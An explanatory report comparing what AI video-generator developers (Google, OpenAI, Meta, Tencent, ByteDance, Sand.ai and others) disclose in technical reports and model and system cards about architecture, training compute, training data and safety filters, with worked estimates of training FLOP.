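# Technical reports and system cards for AI video generators: what they disclose and what they omit

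## What are these documents, and how does a video generator work?

An AI video generator produces short video clips, now usually with sound, from a written prompt. Many also accept images, audio or existing footage. OpenAI, Google, ByteDance and most other leading developers have run their generators on their own servers and given customers access through an app or a programming interface, so outsiders can see the clips but not the model itself. Some developers instead release open-weight models, which anyone can download, but outsiders can't tell from the weights which videos the developer used for training. Most of what outsiders can learn about how either kind of model was built and tested comes from documents the developer wrote.

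### The documents and where they come from

A technical report is a developer's paper on how it built a model and how the model performs. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) calls such reports "similar to academic papers", and their natural readers are other researchers. Technical reports on video generators vary widely in detail and run from two pages to about a hundred. *Veo*, Google's report on its Veo 3 generator, has only two paragraphs on the model and its training data, and gives no parameter count or benchmark of video quality. Nearly everything else in the report concerns safety.

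A model card is a short, structured summary of a model's design, intended use, evaluation and limits. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by Google researchers, introduced the format. The paper focused on classifiers, and its two examples were programs that detect smiles in photographs and toxic comments. It proposed the cards because a good average score can hide bad results for particular groups of people. It cites the case of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face, a fault discovered only after the systems were in use. A card of one or two pages would give a model's results for each group, and for combinations such as age and skin type, before anyone relied on the model.

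Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups and conditions across which results may differ), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. They also listed seven kinds of reader, including machine-learning practitioners, policymakers, and the people a model affects. They acknowledged that training data "may not be possible to provide in practice", and they did not ask companies to reveal proprietary training techniques. If a developer could not describe the data in detail, they still asked for a minimum, such as the mix of groups and conditions in the training set. The developer of a video generator can therefore follow the original proposal while disclosing very little about its data and methods, but it must still say something about the training data.

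The format also fits a generator less well than a classifier. A smile detector is right or wrong about each photograph, so its error rate can be calculated for each group of people, but a prompt asking for a doctor has no single correct video. For Veo, Google's nearest equivalent was to generate 2,240 videos, 16 for each of 140 professions, and sort the people in them by perceived skin tone, age and gender. Google reports that the model appears to skew towards lighter skin tones when the prompt does not specify race, but it does not say by how much, which is the figure Mitchell and colleagues wanted a card to contain.

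Model cards have often fallen short of the original proposal. *MetaGAI* (2026), a benchmark for generating such cards automatically, reports that Liang and colleagues analysed a large number of them in 2024 and found that sections on evaluation and limitations were often missing or incomplete. For example, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash* (2026), the card for a newer Google video model, is addressed to developers, only one of the seven readerships in the original proposal. Its first version, from May 2026, postponed all results on the model's capabilities until Google DeepMind opened the model to business customers. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a dated index, shows an update on 27 August. Google also keeps internal model cards that record safety and performance metrics, and the Veo report explains that Google uses them to decide what to communicate externally. The public card is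 therefore probably a selection from a fuller one.

System cards extend the idea from the trained model to the product around it, including its filters, usage policies and safety tests. They suit readers who have to judge the product, such as customers and regulators. This wider scope matters because the same trained network can be deployed with strong filters or none. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes two rounds of testing, of which only the second is relevant to what a customer could have generated. In early 2024, testers tried a version of Sora without the safeguards of the later product. Between September and December of that year, testers in nine countries used the product itself and went through more than 15,000 generations while OpenAI was still adjusting the safeguards.

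OpenAI's card also records decisions that the 2018 format has no heading for. At launch, the company allowed only users aged 18 or over. It let paying users download clips without the visible watermark because artists in the early trial had found it a hindrance.

The remaining kind of document is the training-content summary, which Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act requires from providers of general-purpose AI models. This is the Act's category for broadly capable models, and it can include video generators. The developer writes the summary by answering questions in an official template. It is meant for the public, especially copyright holders.

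### From a training clip to a finished video

Most published research on video generation uses diffusion, in which a network turns random noise into a picture step by step. *Evolution of Video Generative Foundations* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted 321 diffusion papers at the top computer-vision conferences in 2025, and 37 on the main alternative, autoregressive models, which predict a video piece by piece as a language model predicts words. These counts cover only papers, so a company that publishes nothing about its design could be using either method. Google confirms that Veo 3 uses latent diffusion, which is diffusion on a compressed version of the video.

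A developer might collect a five-second training clip of a dog on a beach, at 24 frames a second and 1280 by 720 pixels. The clip needs a caption before a model can use it to learn to follow prompts. Hu and colleagues point out that existing captions tend to describe a static event ("a dog running") and miss how the dog accelerates, turns left and then jumps. Developers therefore have other AI models write new captions. Google used several of its Gemini models to caption Veo's training data at different levels of detail, then filtered out unsafe captions and personal information, and removed clips whose content nearly duplicated that of others. A document could disclose many details about this stage, including where the clip came from, how many hours of video the developer collected, which model wrote the captions and what share of the material the filters removed.

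The clip is too big to work on directly: 120 frames of 921,600 pixels, each with three colour values, make about 332 million numbers. It is therefore compressed by an autoencoder, a network trained to compress video and to turn the result back into frames. Suppose the autoencoder shrinks height and width eightfold and time fourfold, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining point. The clip is then a block of 160 by 90 by 30 points, or about 6.9 million numbers, which is 48 times smaller. Researchers call this block the latent. A developer can state the compression factors in one line, and they matter to users because the autoencoder has to invent any detail it discarded when it turns the latent back into frames. Veo 3 has a separate autoencoder for sound, and the diffusion process runs on the audio and video latents together.

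Next the training program damages the latent on purpose. It mixes the clean latent $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = a_t z_0 + b_t \epsilon$$

The step number $t$ sets the proportions. At low $t$ the dog is still nearly intact, and at the highest $t$ almost nothing but noise remains. A second network receives the noisy latent, the step number and the caption $c$, and has to work out which noise the program added. Hu and colleagues write the quantity that training makes as small as possible like this:

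$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)\|^2$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of the noise, $\theta$ stands for its learned weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many clips, noise samples and steps. The formula gives the average squared difference between the noise the program added and the noise the network predicted. (Some models predict a closely related quantity instead.) The network can improve its predictions only by learning what dogs, beaches and jumps look like, and how captions relate to them.

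In current models this network is usually a diffusion transformer. It cuts the latent into small patches, which OpenAI called spacetime patches in its account of the first Sora, and compares every patch with every other. This helps keep the dog looking the same from one frame to the next, but it takes a lot of computation. If each patch covers two by two points, the example clip has 108,000 patches and about 11.7 billion pairs. A ten-second clip has twice as many patches and four times as many pairs, which is one reason generators still produce seconds of video at a time, not hours.

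The facts to disclose at this stage are the number of parameters (the learned weights), the number of active parameters (those used for any one piece of input) and the training compute in FLOP (the number of arithmetic operations). A developer can also withhold the generation method. In the May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind describes the system only as "a transformer-based model". Transformers can run either diffusion or autoregressive generation, so readers of the card cannot tell which one the model uses.

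Once the model is trained, a customer types a prompt asking for a dog jumping over driftwood. In a commercial product, the prompt first goes to an input filter, which may reject it. If it passes, the program fills a latent with random noise, and the transformer removes a little of the noise at a time, guided by the prompt, until the latent is clean. Each step runs the transformer again, so the number of steps largely determines how long the customer waits and how much the clip costs to make. The autoencoder then turns the latent into frames. The model generates the clip instead of retrieving it from an archive, but it can nearly reproduce a clip that appeared too often in its training data. Google cites this risk as its reason for removing near-duplicates.

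Output filters check the finished clip before the customer sees it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes running video frames, audio transcripts and written descriptions of the scene through several safety models, including one the company trained to reason about its content policies. OpenAI was more specific about the first Sora, saying that its output classifiers scanned two frames per second. At that rate, they would have scanned ten of the 120 frames in the example clip.

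A filter can miss violating items or block harmless ones, and a document can give a rate for each mistake. Recall is the share of violating items the filter catches, so a recall of 96% means that 4 of every 100 get through. Blocking harmless items is called over-refusal. A developer can easily raise recall by blocking more of everything, so readers need both figures to judge a filter.

The last step is to add provenance signals, which mark the clip as AI-made. Google puts an invisible watermark called SynthID into Veo's output. OpenAI marked Sora 2 videos with a visible moving watermark and C2PA metadata, a signed record of origin inside the file.

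### The main models in December 2026

Google's newest generator is Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash. Nangia (2026) announced it on 5 November in *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash*, with clips of up to 15 seconds and a 30% lower price. Google DeepMind's index lists a model card with the same date. The index also lists cards for Veo 3, last updated on 13 January 2026, and the smaller Veo 3.1 Lite, updated on 8 April. It has no separate entry for the full Veo 3.1.

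Many of the other new releases come from China. On 31 July 2026 ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5, which doubled its maximum clip length to 30 seconds, and MiniMax released H3 as an open model the same day, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *全球首个千亿级MoE视频模型开源* (2026). Kuaishou released Kling 4.0 in the autumn, also with 30-second clips. In *Kling AI drops version 4.0 with stereo audio, multilingual lip sync* (2026), gen-ai.news judged it competitive with Seedance 2.5 and Alibaba's latest Wan model, Wan 3.0, but not clearly ahead. Earlier Wan models and Tencent's HunyuanVideo are open, and their technical reports are much more detailed than Google's on Veo. Meta's report on Movie Gen is also much more detailed than Google's, although Meta never released the model's weights.

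The newest model is MAGI-2, from the Beijing start-up Sand.ai, which openly released a smaller preview in August. The company launched the full model on 24 November 2026 with a blog post, *MAGI-2* (2026), and promised open releases and a detailed technical report soon.

Runway, an American company, introduced its Gen-4.5 model on 1 December 2025. In the launch post, Runway (2025) claimed significant advances in "pre-training data efficiency" but gave no figures. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* lists no newer Runway video model between mid-September and 20 November 2026, but it lists Seedance 2.5 Flash and Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash among the models Runway customers can now use. Reselling other companies' models makes safety documents harder to interpret, because a model card still applies wherever the model runs, while the filters and policies in a system card may change with the company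 that sells access.

Midjourney, best known for still images, has offered video models since June 2025. OpenAI closed the Sora 2 product in April 2026, but the Sora 2 system card is still public and contains numerical filter scores.

### Four levels of disclosure

These documents differ too much in length and purpose to be compared fairly as a whole. It works better to take one fact at a time, such as the number of parameters or a filter's recall, and check how fully the developer has disclosed it.

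At the lowest level of disclosure, a fact is **not mentioned**. In the Sora 2 system card, OpenAI calls the model "our new state of the art video and audio generation model" and adds that it builds on the first Sora, but doesn't describe its architecture. Less than ten months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed in the first Sora's system card that the model was a diffusion model with a transformer architecture.

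A fact is **mentioned** when the developer refers to it without giving an amount or enough detail to rule out many possibilities. For example, Gemini Omni Flash was "trained on audio, video, image, and text data", according to its May 2026 card. The same would be true of almost any generator that makes video with sound from a written prompt.

A fact is **quantified** when a document gives a number for it that outsiders have to take on trust. In the Sora 2 card, OpenAI reports that its filters blocked 96.04% of unsafe results in tests on adult content that did not involve a real person's likeness, which means about 4 in 100 got through. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because OpenAI did not publish the prompts with the card.

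At the highest level, a claim is **checkable by an outsider**, even if it contains no number. OpenAI promised "C2PA metadata on all assets" from its own Sora 2 products. While the service was open, any user could download a clip and look for the metadata, and one newly downloaded clip without it would have shown the promise to be false. The same list of safeguards includes internal tools for detecting Sora's output, but no outsider could try them.

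A fact's level can change after publication. Sand.ai's figure of 480 billion parameters for MAGI-2 is quantified for now, and it will become checkable when the company releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can count the parameters.

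## How much do developers disclose about architecture and computing power?

Sand.ai's launch post for MAGI-2 includes two numbers that can be used to estimate how much computing the training took. OpenAI's system card for Sora 2 and Google's documents on Veo 3 and Gemini Omni Flash include no such numbers. Other developers have published more than Sand.ai, including layer counts, compression factors and, in Meta's case, the number of chips used at each stage of training.

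### The fullest reports

Meta published *Movie Gen* (2024) in October 2024. A year later, *Summer-22B* (2025), Ryu and Han's report on a video model they trained at the company fal, still described it as one of the most detailed public accounts of large-scale video training. Meta's main video model has 30 billion parameters and generates clips of up to 16 seconds. Its autoencoder shrinks time, height and width eightfold each. At that compression, the five-second clip of a dog on a beach would become 54,000 patches, half as many as with fourfold compression in time, and the transformer would compare a quarter as many pairs of patches.

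Outsiders can't count the parameters without the weights, but they can check the figure by calculation. The transformer has 48 layers and represents each patch as 6,144 numbers. Each layer has four 6,144 by 6,144 matrices for comparing patches with each other and four more for relating them to the prompt. Another three 6,144 by 16,384 matrices process each patch separately. That makes about 604 million weights per layer, or 29 billion in all, and smaller components could plausibly account for the remaining billion.

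Meta also lists the number of GPUs, the batch size and the number of steps for each stage of pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from most of its data. Training began with 1.94 billion small still images on 1,536 Nvidia H100 GPUs, because such images cover many subjects and take little computing power to process. Meta then added about 395 million low-resolution video samples on up to 6,144 GPUs, and finally about 74 million at 768 by 768 pixels. At 700 watts each, 6,144 GPUs draw up to 4.3 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

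Two months later Tencent published *HunyuanVideo* (2024), with the stated aim of closing the gap between closed and open models. The model has 13 billion parameters, and its autoencoder shrinks time fourfold and height and width eightfold. Tencent also explained how it chose the size. It trained seven smaller models, from 92 million to 6.6 billion parameters, and recorded which size made the smallest errors for a given amount of computing. It did this for images first and then for video, and fitted a pair of equations to each set of results. These are the equations for video:

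$$N = 0.0189\,C^{0.3618}, \qquad D = 0.0108\,C^{0.6289}$$

$C$ is the computing budget in units of $10^{15}$ FLOP, $N$ is the best number of parameters in billions, and $D$ is the best amount of training data in billions of tokens. In a video model, a token is one patch of the latent as the transformer receives it. If 13 billion parameters was the best size, the equations give a budget of about $7 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and about 920 billion tokens of data. The equations for images give a further $5.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP and 740 billion tokens.

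These figures cover only the first stages of image and video training. Tencent also considered the cost of running the model when it settled on 13 billion parameters, so the real budget may have been different. In its section on hardware, Tencent names its network and scheduling system and reports "training stability" of 99.5%, but doesn't give the number of GPUs.

Alibaba's *Wan* (2025) covers models of 1.3 billion and 14 billion parameters. It describes the autoencoder in particular detail. The autoencoder has the same compression factors as HunyuanVideo's and only 127 million parameters. Alibaba trained it first on still images, then on five-frame clips of 128 by 128 pixels, and finally on higher-quality videos of varying size and length. It processes at most four frames at a time and keeps some information from earlier frames, which prevents long videos from exhausting the computer's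 memory.

Outsiders can check claims like these when the developer releases the autoencoder. Tencent, for example, reports that HunyuanVideo's autoencoder reproduced a set of test videos with a fidelity of 35.39 decibels, compared with 30.15 to 33.22 for three open rivals. Anyone with the files can compress the same videos, restore them and measure the loss.

Tencent's next report, *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025), describes a smaller model of 8.3 billion parameters that can run on consumer GPUs. The autoencoder shrinks height and width sixteenfold instead of eightfold. A table lists eight training stages, which start with 5 billion small images, move on to 800 million low-resolution clips and then 100 million clips at 720p, and end with two sets of a million selected clips. The table gives the amount of data but not how many times the model went through it, so readers can't estimate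 the computing power used from the table alone.

Sand.ai has published less about MAGI-2 so far, but the launch post explains the main design choice. The model is a mixture of experts, in which a small routing program sends each token to a few specialised sub-networks and leaves the rest idle. About 28 billion of the model's 480 billion parameters are active for any one token. The August preview had 114 billion parameters, with 6 billion active per token.

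In a conventional mixture of experts, the program first chooses experts for each token, then sends the whole token to the GPUs that hold those experts. Traffic between GPUs grows with the number of experts chosen, and some GPUs end up with far more work than others. *MAGI-2* describes a program that first cuts each token into slices and sends each slice to a fixed GPU, then chooses among the experts there, so the amount of traffic is known in advance. Sand.ai writes that it chose this design more for its ability to scale across many machines than for better videos.

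Outsiders can already examine the preview, because Sand.ai's download page, *MAGI 2 preview*, links to the weights and a technical report. Running the model takes eight of Nvidia's Hopper data-centre GPUs, so far fewer people can test it than can download it.

### Documents with few or no figures

ByteDance's *Seedance 2.0* (2026) is a long paper that discloses very little about the model. It has more than twenty tables of ratings, on subjects as narrow as Chinese opera and animal sounds. ByteDance says only that the model's design is a "unified, highly efficient, and large-scale architecture", and the paper goes straight from the introduction to the evaluation. It does give precise details of what customers can do, all of which they could have found out by using the product. They can generate clips of 4 to 15 seconds at 480p or 720p, and supply up to nine images, three video clips and three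 audio clips as references.

OpenAI's system card for the first Sora describes the model as a diffusion transformer that works on spacetime patches, as its technical report of February 2024 did. A specialist can tell from this what kind of model Sora is, but the description omits the parameter count, compression factor and amount of computing power. OpenAI also credits the transformer with "superior scaling performance" but gives no measurements, whereas Tencent measured this property on seven models and published the results as equations. OpenAI did not describe the method for Sora 2.

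Google's single paragraph on Veo 3's design is about as informative as OpenAI's on the first Sora. Google calls diffusion "the de facto standard approach" for such models, so a specialist would have guessed most of what the paragraph discloses.

The May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash has one sentence on architecture and a longer entry on hardware. Google DeepMind says it used its own chips, called TPUs, and two software packages, JAX and ML Pathways, but doesn't give the number of chips, their generation or how long they ran. The entry explains why TPUs are good for training large language models and links their efficiency to Google's commitment to sustainability, without giving a figure for energy. It reads like general text about TPUs that would fit almost any Google model.

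| Document | Parameters | Other information on design and training |
|---|---|---|
| *Movie Gen* | 30 billion | 8×8×8 compression (time, height, width); up to 6,144 GPUs; steps and batch sizes for each stage |
| *HunyuanVideo* | 13 billion | 4×8×8 compression; equations relating size, data and computing |
| *Wan* | 1.3 billion and 14 billion | 4×8×8 compression; size and training stages of the autoencoder |
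| *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* | 8.3 billion | 4×16×16 compression; data volumes for eight stages |
| *MAGI-2* | 480 billion, about 28 billion active | 4 trillion training tokens |
| OpenAI on Sora | None | Diffusion transformer working on spacetime patches |
| Google on Veo 3 | None | Latent diffusion with separate autoencoders for picture and sound |
| Google DeepMind on Gemini Omni Flash | None | "Transformer-based"; TPUs, JAX and ML Pathways |
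| *Seedance 2.0* | None | "Large-scale" |
| OpenAI on Sora 2 | None | None |

### What outsiders can calculate

Researchers often estimate training compute with a simple rule:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the model processes in training. For each token, the network does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter to make its prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per active parameter, for a total of about six.

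MAGI-2 has about 28 billion active parameters, and Sand.ai puts its pre-training data at 4 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (28 \times 10^{9}) \times (4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.7 \times 10^{23}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Developers need to disclose active as well as total parameters. Someone who knew only the total, 480 billion, would estimate training compute at $1.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, 17 times the estimate based on active parameters. The higher figure is above the $10^{25}$ FLOP threshold at which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

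The estimate is still rough. Sand.ai gives the size of the training data, and if the model went through some of it more than once, the computing was higher in proportion. Later training and the separate step that enlarges clips to 1080p come on top. The biggest problem, though, is attention, the comparison of every patch with every other. The rule assumes that each token costs the same however long the clip is, but full attention makes each token more expensive in a longer clip. A better formula adds a term for this:

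$$C \approx (6N + 12\,n\,d\,L)\,D$$

The new symbols are the number of layers $n$, the width $d$ (how many numbers represent each patch) and the number of tokens $L$ in one clip. Meta published all three for Movie Gen, so the error can be calculated. A low-resolution clip had up to 8,192 tokens, and attention added about 16% to the simple rule's estimate. A clip at 768 by 768 pixels had up to 73,728 tokens, and attention added about 145%. The simple rule therefore gives less than half of the true amount of computation for the final stage of pre-training. Meta reports that most of its training FLOP went into that stage.

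Meta's table of training stages also allows an estimate of the computing used for all of Movie Gen's pre-training. If every clip had the maximum length, the model processed about 9.2 trillion tokens. The simple rule gives $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and the formula with attention gives about $3.2 \times 10^{24}$. Both estimates are too high because many clips were shorter. Even so, Movie Gen may well have needed more computing to train than MAGI-2, which has sixteen times as many total parameters, so parameter counts alone can be misleading about the scale of a training run.

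The attention term for MAGI-2 can't be calculated until Sand.ai releases the technical report, in which it has promised full architectural specifications. If attention added as much as it did in Movie Gen's last stage, the total would be about $1.6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. It could also add much less, because some developers skip many of the comparisons. Tencent did this in HunyuanVideo 1.5 and reports that it made the model generate a ten-second 720p clip 1.87 times as fast.

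Costs are harder to estimate, because very few developers disclose them. Ryu and Han are an exception: they put the cost of their whole project at about $300,000, including $150,000 for computing, and they trained on about 500 billion tokens. If the "22B" in the model's name stands for 22 billion parameters, as is usual, the simple rule gives $6.6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, a tenth of the figure for MAGI-2. At the same price per operation, the computing for MAGI-2's pre-training would have cost about $1.5 million. This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, because prices and efficiency vary between companies. It also leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments.

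No such estimate is possible for Veo 3, Gemini Omni Flash or Sora 2, because the documents on them give neither a parameter count nor a number of tokens. Another method is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the training time and the share of their capacity in use. But Google DeepMind discloses only that the chips for Gemini Omni Flash were TPUs, and the documents on the other two don't mention training hardware. An outsider therefore can't tell from these documents whether any of the three models took more computing to train than MAGI-2, or how much energy their training used.

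### Does competition justify the secrecy?

In an earlier case, OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left the model's size, hardware and training compute out of its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, a language model. Disclosure can help competitors because developers learn what works by running expensive experiments, and rivals can use published results without paying to run the experiments themselves.

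The open reports include several details that competitors can use. Tencent found that Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), reached a lower error than the usual optimizer in half as many steps. This finding could save a lot of money for a competitor who had never tried Muon on video. Meta describes a fix that other teams can copy. Its autoencoder produced videos with odd spots, which Meta traced to extreme values in the latent and removed by penalising such values during training.

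Developers read their rivals' reports. Tencent's first HunyuanVideo paper, published two months after Movie Gen, tested Meta's schedule for removing noise and found that Tencent's own schedule gave better pictures when the model had only ten steps. The report on HunyuanVideo 1.5 used the published parameter counts of Alibaba's Wan 2.2 to argue that Wan was inefficient, and presented Tencent's model as a more efficient alternative.

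Architecture figures can also reveal what a product costs to run. HunyuanVideo has 60 layers with a width of 3,072. If its patches cover two by two points of the latent, a clip of 129 frames at 720p has about 119,000 tokens. Generating it in 50 steps takes roughly $7 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, about three quarters of it for attention. Anyone who knows the rental price of a GPU can turn this into an approximate cost per clip, which a company that sells clips may not want because it could expose its profit margin to customers.

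Yet Tencent, Alibaba and Sand.ai published these details while competing in the same market, and Sand.ai is a start-up that sells access to its models. They also benefit from each other's openness. HunyuanVideo 1.5 uses Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, one of Tencent's main rivals in video, to interpret prompts. It was also trained with Muon, an optimizer developed outside Tencent.

Ryu and Han's experience suggests one reason why publishing an architecture may hurt a developer less than it seems. The choice of architecture mattered less than they had expected, and preparing the data took most of their effort. They describe their architecture openly but keep the specific sources of their videos secret, as one would expect if data is the greater advantage. But their project was small, and architecture may matter more at the scale of MAGI-2, where traffic between GPUs becomes a serious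 obstacle.

A company can publish its model's architecture and stay in business, but the cases here don't show what a market leader such as Google or OpenAI would lose by publishing everything. Tencent presented HunyuanVideo as a challenge to closed models that were ahead, and a challenger has more to gain from attention and from outside developers who improve its model. Meta gets most of its revenue from advertising and had little to lose by describing a video model it never released. ByteDance had a leading model in April 2026 and described almost nothing. MAGI-2 is less than two weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether openness will hurt Sand.ai.

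Competition is a much stronger reason to withhold some facts than others. A detailed recipe would save a rival work, but the total training compute doesn't explain how to build anything. The general type of model is even less useful to a competitor when nearly everyone uses the same type. OpenAI disclosed the type for the first Sora but not for Sora 2, and it is hard to see what advantage withholding it protected. The competitive reason is even weaker now that OpenAI has closed the product, unless it is using the same design in something new.

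### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual study led by researchers at Stanford University, measures how much large AI companies disclose. A company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies. The indicators cover how the company built its flagship model (including the data and computing power), what the model can do, what risks it carries, and how people use it after release.

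In the 2025 edition, the average score fell to 40 out of 100, from 58 the year before. Part of the fall may come from changes in the study, since the researchers added new indicators and assessed some companies, including Alibaba and xAI, for the first time. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Midjourney and xAI, which both offer video generators, shared last place with 14 points. Google, OpenAI and Meta were in the middle. IBM, which does not compete in video, came first with 95, so a commercial company can satisfy nearly all of the indicators.

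The index is only an indirect guide to video models because it assesses one flagship model per company, and for Google, OpenAI and Meta that is a language model. A company can also earn points for its usage policies while keeping its computing secret, so two companies with the same score may have disclosed different things. Under the same indicators, Google's report on Veo 3 and OpenAI's card for Sora 2 would not earn either model a point for disclosing its size or training compute.

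## What do developers say about their training videos?

Ryu and Han put most of their effort into preparing data, so outsiders could learn the most from what developers disclose about training data. In the May 2026 card for Gemini Omni Flash, Google DeepMind describes the training data in 41 words and the hardware in more than twice as many.

### Four voluntary statements

OpenAI gave a fuller account in its card for the first Sora, which lists three kinds of data. The first is publicly available data, mostly from "industry-standard machine learning datasets" and web crawls, in which a program copies material from websites. The second is data that OpenAI commissioned or obtained through partnerships. The third is feedback from AI trainers, red teamers and employees.

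"Publicly available" means only that anyone can watch a video. A film trailer on YouTube is publicly available, but the studio still owns the copyright. OpenAI named only one partner, Pond5, which is Shutterstock's library of stock footage. But in the system card, OpenAI describes the partnership as being for "building and delivering AI-generated images", so readers can't be sure that it trained Sora on Pond5's videos.

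In the Sora 2 card, OpenAI kept three broad categories of data but dropped its mentions of datasets, web crawls and Pond5. It added information that "our users" provide or generate. OpenAI doesn't explain whether this means prompts, uploads or finished clips, which matters to anyone who gave the app a recording of their own face. The passage begins "Like OpenAI's other models", so it is probably standard wording that has little to do with video.

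Google described how it processed its training data but not where the data came from. Its *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) lists "audio, video, and image data", captions by several Gemini models, filters for compliance, safety and quality, and the removal of near-duplicates "across various sources". The phrase "various sources" is the only reference to the data's origin. Google also filtered out "personally identifiable information". This probably means names and similar details in the captions, because a model trained without any faces could not generate one, but the wording is ambiguous. The card for Gemini Omni Flash, published a year later, omits this filter, the Gemini captioners and the "various sources".

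| | Sora (December 2024) | Veo 3 (May 2025) | Sora 2 (September 2025) | Gemini Omni Flash (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named sources | One partner, Pond5 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Quantity | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Licence status | Public and partner data listed separately | Not mentioned | Public and partner data listed separately | Not mentioned |
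| Cut-off date | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Personal data | Not mentioned | Filter mentioned | Users' data mentioned as a source | Not mentioned |

None of the four statements contains a number. OpenAI separates public from partner data but doesn't give the share of either, so its description of Sora's training data would fit 99% scraped video as well as 99% licensed video. All four statements are voluntary, unlike the training-content summaries that EU law requires.

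*MAGI-2* at least gives a quantity, 4 trillion training tokens, but it is hard to convert to hours of video. Ryu and Han's low-resolution clips used roughly 10,000 tokens per 3.4 seconds. At that rate, 4 trillion tokens would be about 375,000 hours. Sharper video takes more tokens per second, and some of MAGI-2's tokens represent sound and text, so the real figure could be several times lower.

### From raw footage to training clips

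Ryu and Han describe the processing step by step. They wrote search queries on a wide range of subjects, used them to collect footage from several sources, and then rebalanced the collection so that no subject dominated. A typical raw video lasted 10 to 20 minutes and contained many scenes, so a clip of a dog on a beach might come from the middle of a family's holiday video.

The developer next cuts each video wherever the scene changes, because a clip that jumped from a breakfast table to a dog on a beach would teach the model that tables turn into beaches. Ryu and Han used a fast program to find most of the cuts, then a slower neural network to find the ones the program missed. They kept clips of 3 to 30 seconds.

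Filters then remove clips that would make poor examples. Ryu and Han removed clips with little colour or almost no movement, such as slideshows and title screens. They also measured how each part of the picture moves, because a clip in which everything slides in the same direction at the same speed is probably a still photograph with a camera effect. A clip is valuable if the dog, the waves and the distant cliffs move differently, since the camera is then probably tracking a real scene. Another program counted faces, because online video contains many people talking to the camera. The last filter was a neural network that rates how good a clip looks.

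Before training the first Sora, OpenAI used safety filters to remove "the most explicit, violent, or otherwise sensitive content," including some hate symbols. It did not publish the threshold or the amount removed.

Developers also look for duplicates, which are common because people re-upload popular videos. One method computes a short code from the frames, so that near-identical clips get near-identical codes. Another compares numerical summaries of the content and can match two clips of the same scene that differ in every pixel. Google's phrase "deduplicated semantically" refers to the second method.

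Finally, a vision-language model, which takes pictures as input and writes text, captions the remaining clips. For the first Sora, OpenAI replaced short captions with highly descriptive ones, using a method it had developed for its image generator DALL·E 3.

*VidaForge* (2026), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and other Chinese institutions, describes a complete pipeline of this kind and gives counts. The researchers split 200,000 videos into 716,000 clips and scored each clip from 0 to 1 on four measures. To pass, a clip needed at least 0.9 for lighting and contrast, 0.1 for movement, 0.1 for attractiveness and 0.5 for freedom from on-screen text. These filters and the removal of duplicates left 352,000 clips, or 49%. All four scores concern quality, so the result doesn't show how much a commercial safety filter removes.

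Ryu and Han's figures allow a rough upper limit on the share of footage kept in a larger project. They mention processing tens of millions of videos. Even 10 million videos of ten minutes each would last about 1.7 million hours. They trained on about 50 million clips, which would last about 420,000 hours at 30 seconds each. They therefore seem to have kept at most a quarter of the footage, and probably much less.

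Most developers disclose too little for outsiders to do even this much. The Shanghai researchers counted the words that recent reports on video models devote to data processing and found that many leading developers give it little or no space. They write that reports such as those on Wan and Seedance cover filtering and captioning but don't consistently specify the full procedure. *Moving Alphabet* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of Sora, HunyuanVideo and Movie Gen. Three of its four authors worked at Meta, which built Movie Gen.

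Developers write even less about where their videos came from. Ryu and Han explain which program they used to decode video files and which bug it had, but they call their sources and search queries proprietary. The Shanghai researchers name their source, a public collection called LLaVA-OneVision-2-Data, and reuse its open licence. They add that third parties may still have rights in the videos. A dataset's licence can't grant rights that belong to the people who filmed the clips, so readers have to trace the videos further back to find out whether those people agreed.

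### What the missing details would reveal

Some of the missing details would help customers predict what a model does well. Zheng and colleagues tested several of these details using synthetic clips of coloured letters drifting across a black background. They knew exactly what each clip contained, so they could change one property of the training data at a time. They measured how closely the letters in a generated video matched the correct ones, in decibels. A gain of 3 decibels means about half the squared error.

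The length of the training clips had a large effect on scores. A model trained only on four-second clips scored 11.1 decibels on four-second videos, but 5.3 on two-second videos and 4.7 on eight-second ones. Training on an equal mix of the three lengths gave at least 12 decibels on each. When two-thirds of the training clips lasted eight seconds, the model did very well at that length but failed on two-second videos, scoring 6.6 decibels. Developers advertise the maximum length of a generated clip. With a table of the training clip lengths, customers could also see whether shorter videos are likely to be worse.

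Caption accuracy mattered even more. Models scored 12.4 decibels when 1% of the stated details were wrong and 6.6 when 5% were wrong. When half were wrong, models produced the requested colour only 21% of the time, compared with 95% after training on correct captions. Extra training on correctly captioned clips recovered at most 55% of the quality lost to moderate errors. Google names Gemini as the captioner for Veo 3 but gives no error rate. Real scenes are far messier than letters on a black background, so quality may drop at a different error rate, but the rate would still be one of the most useful figures a card could contain.

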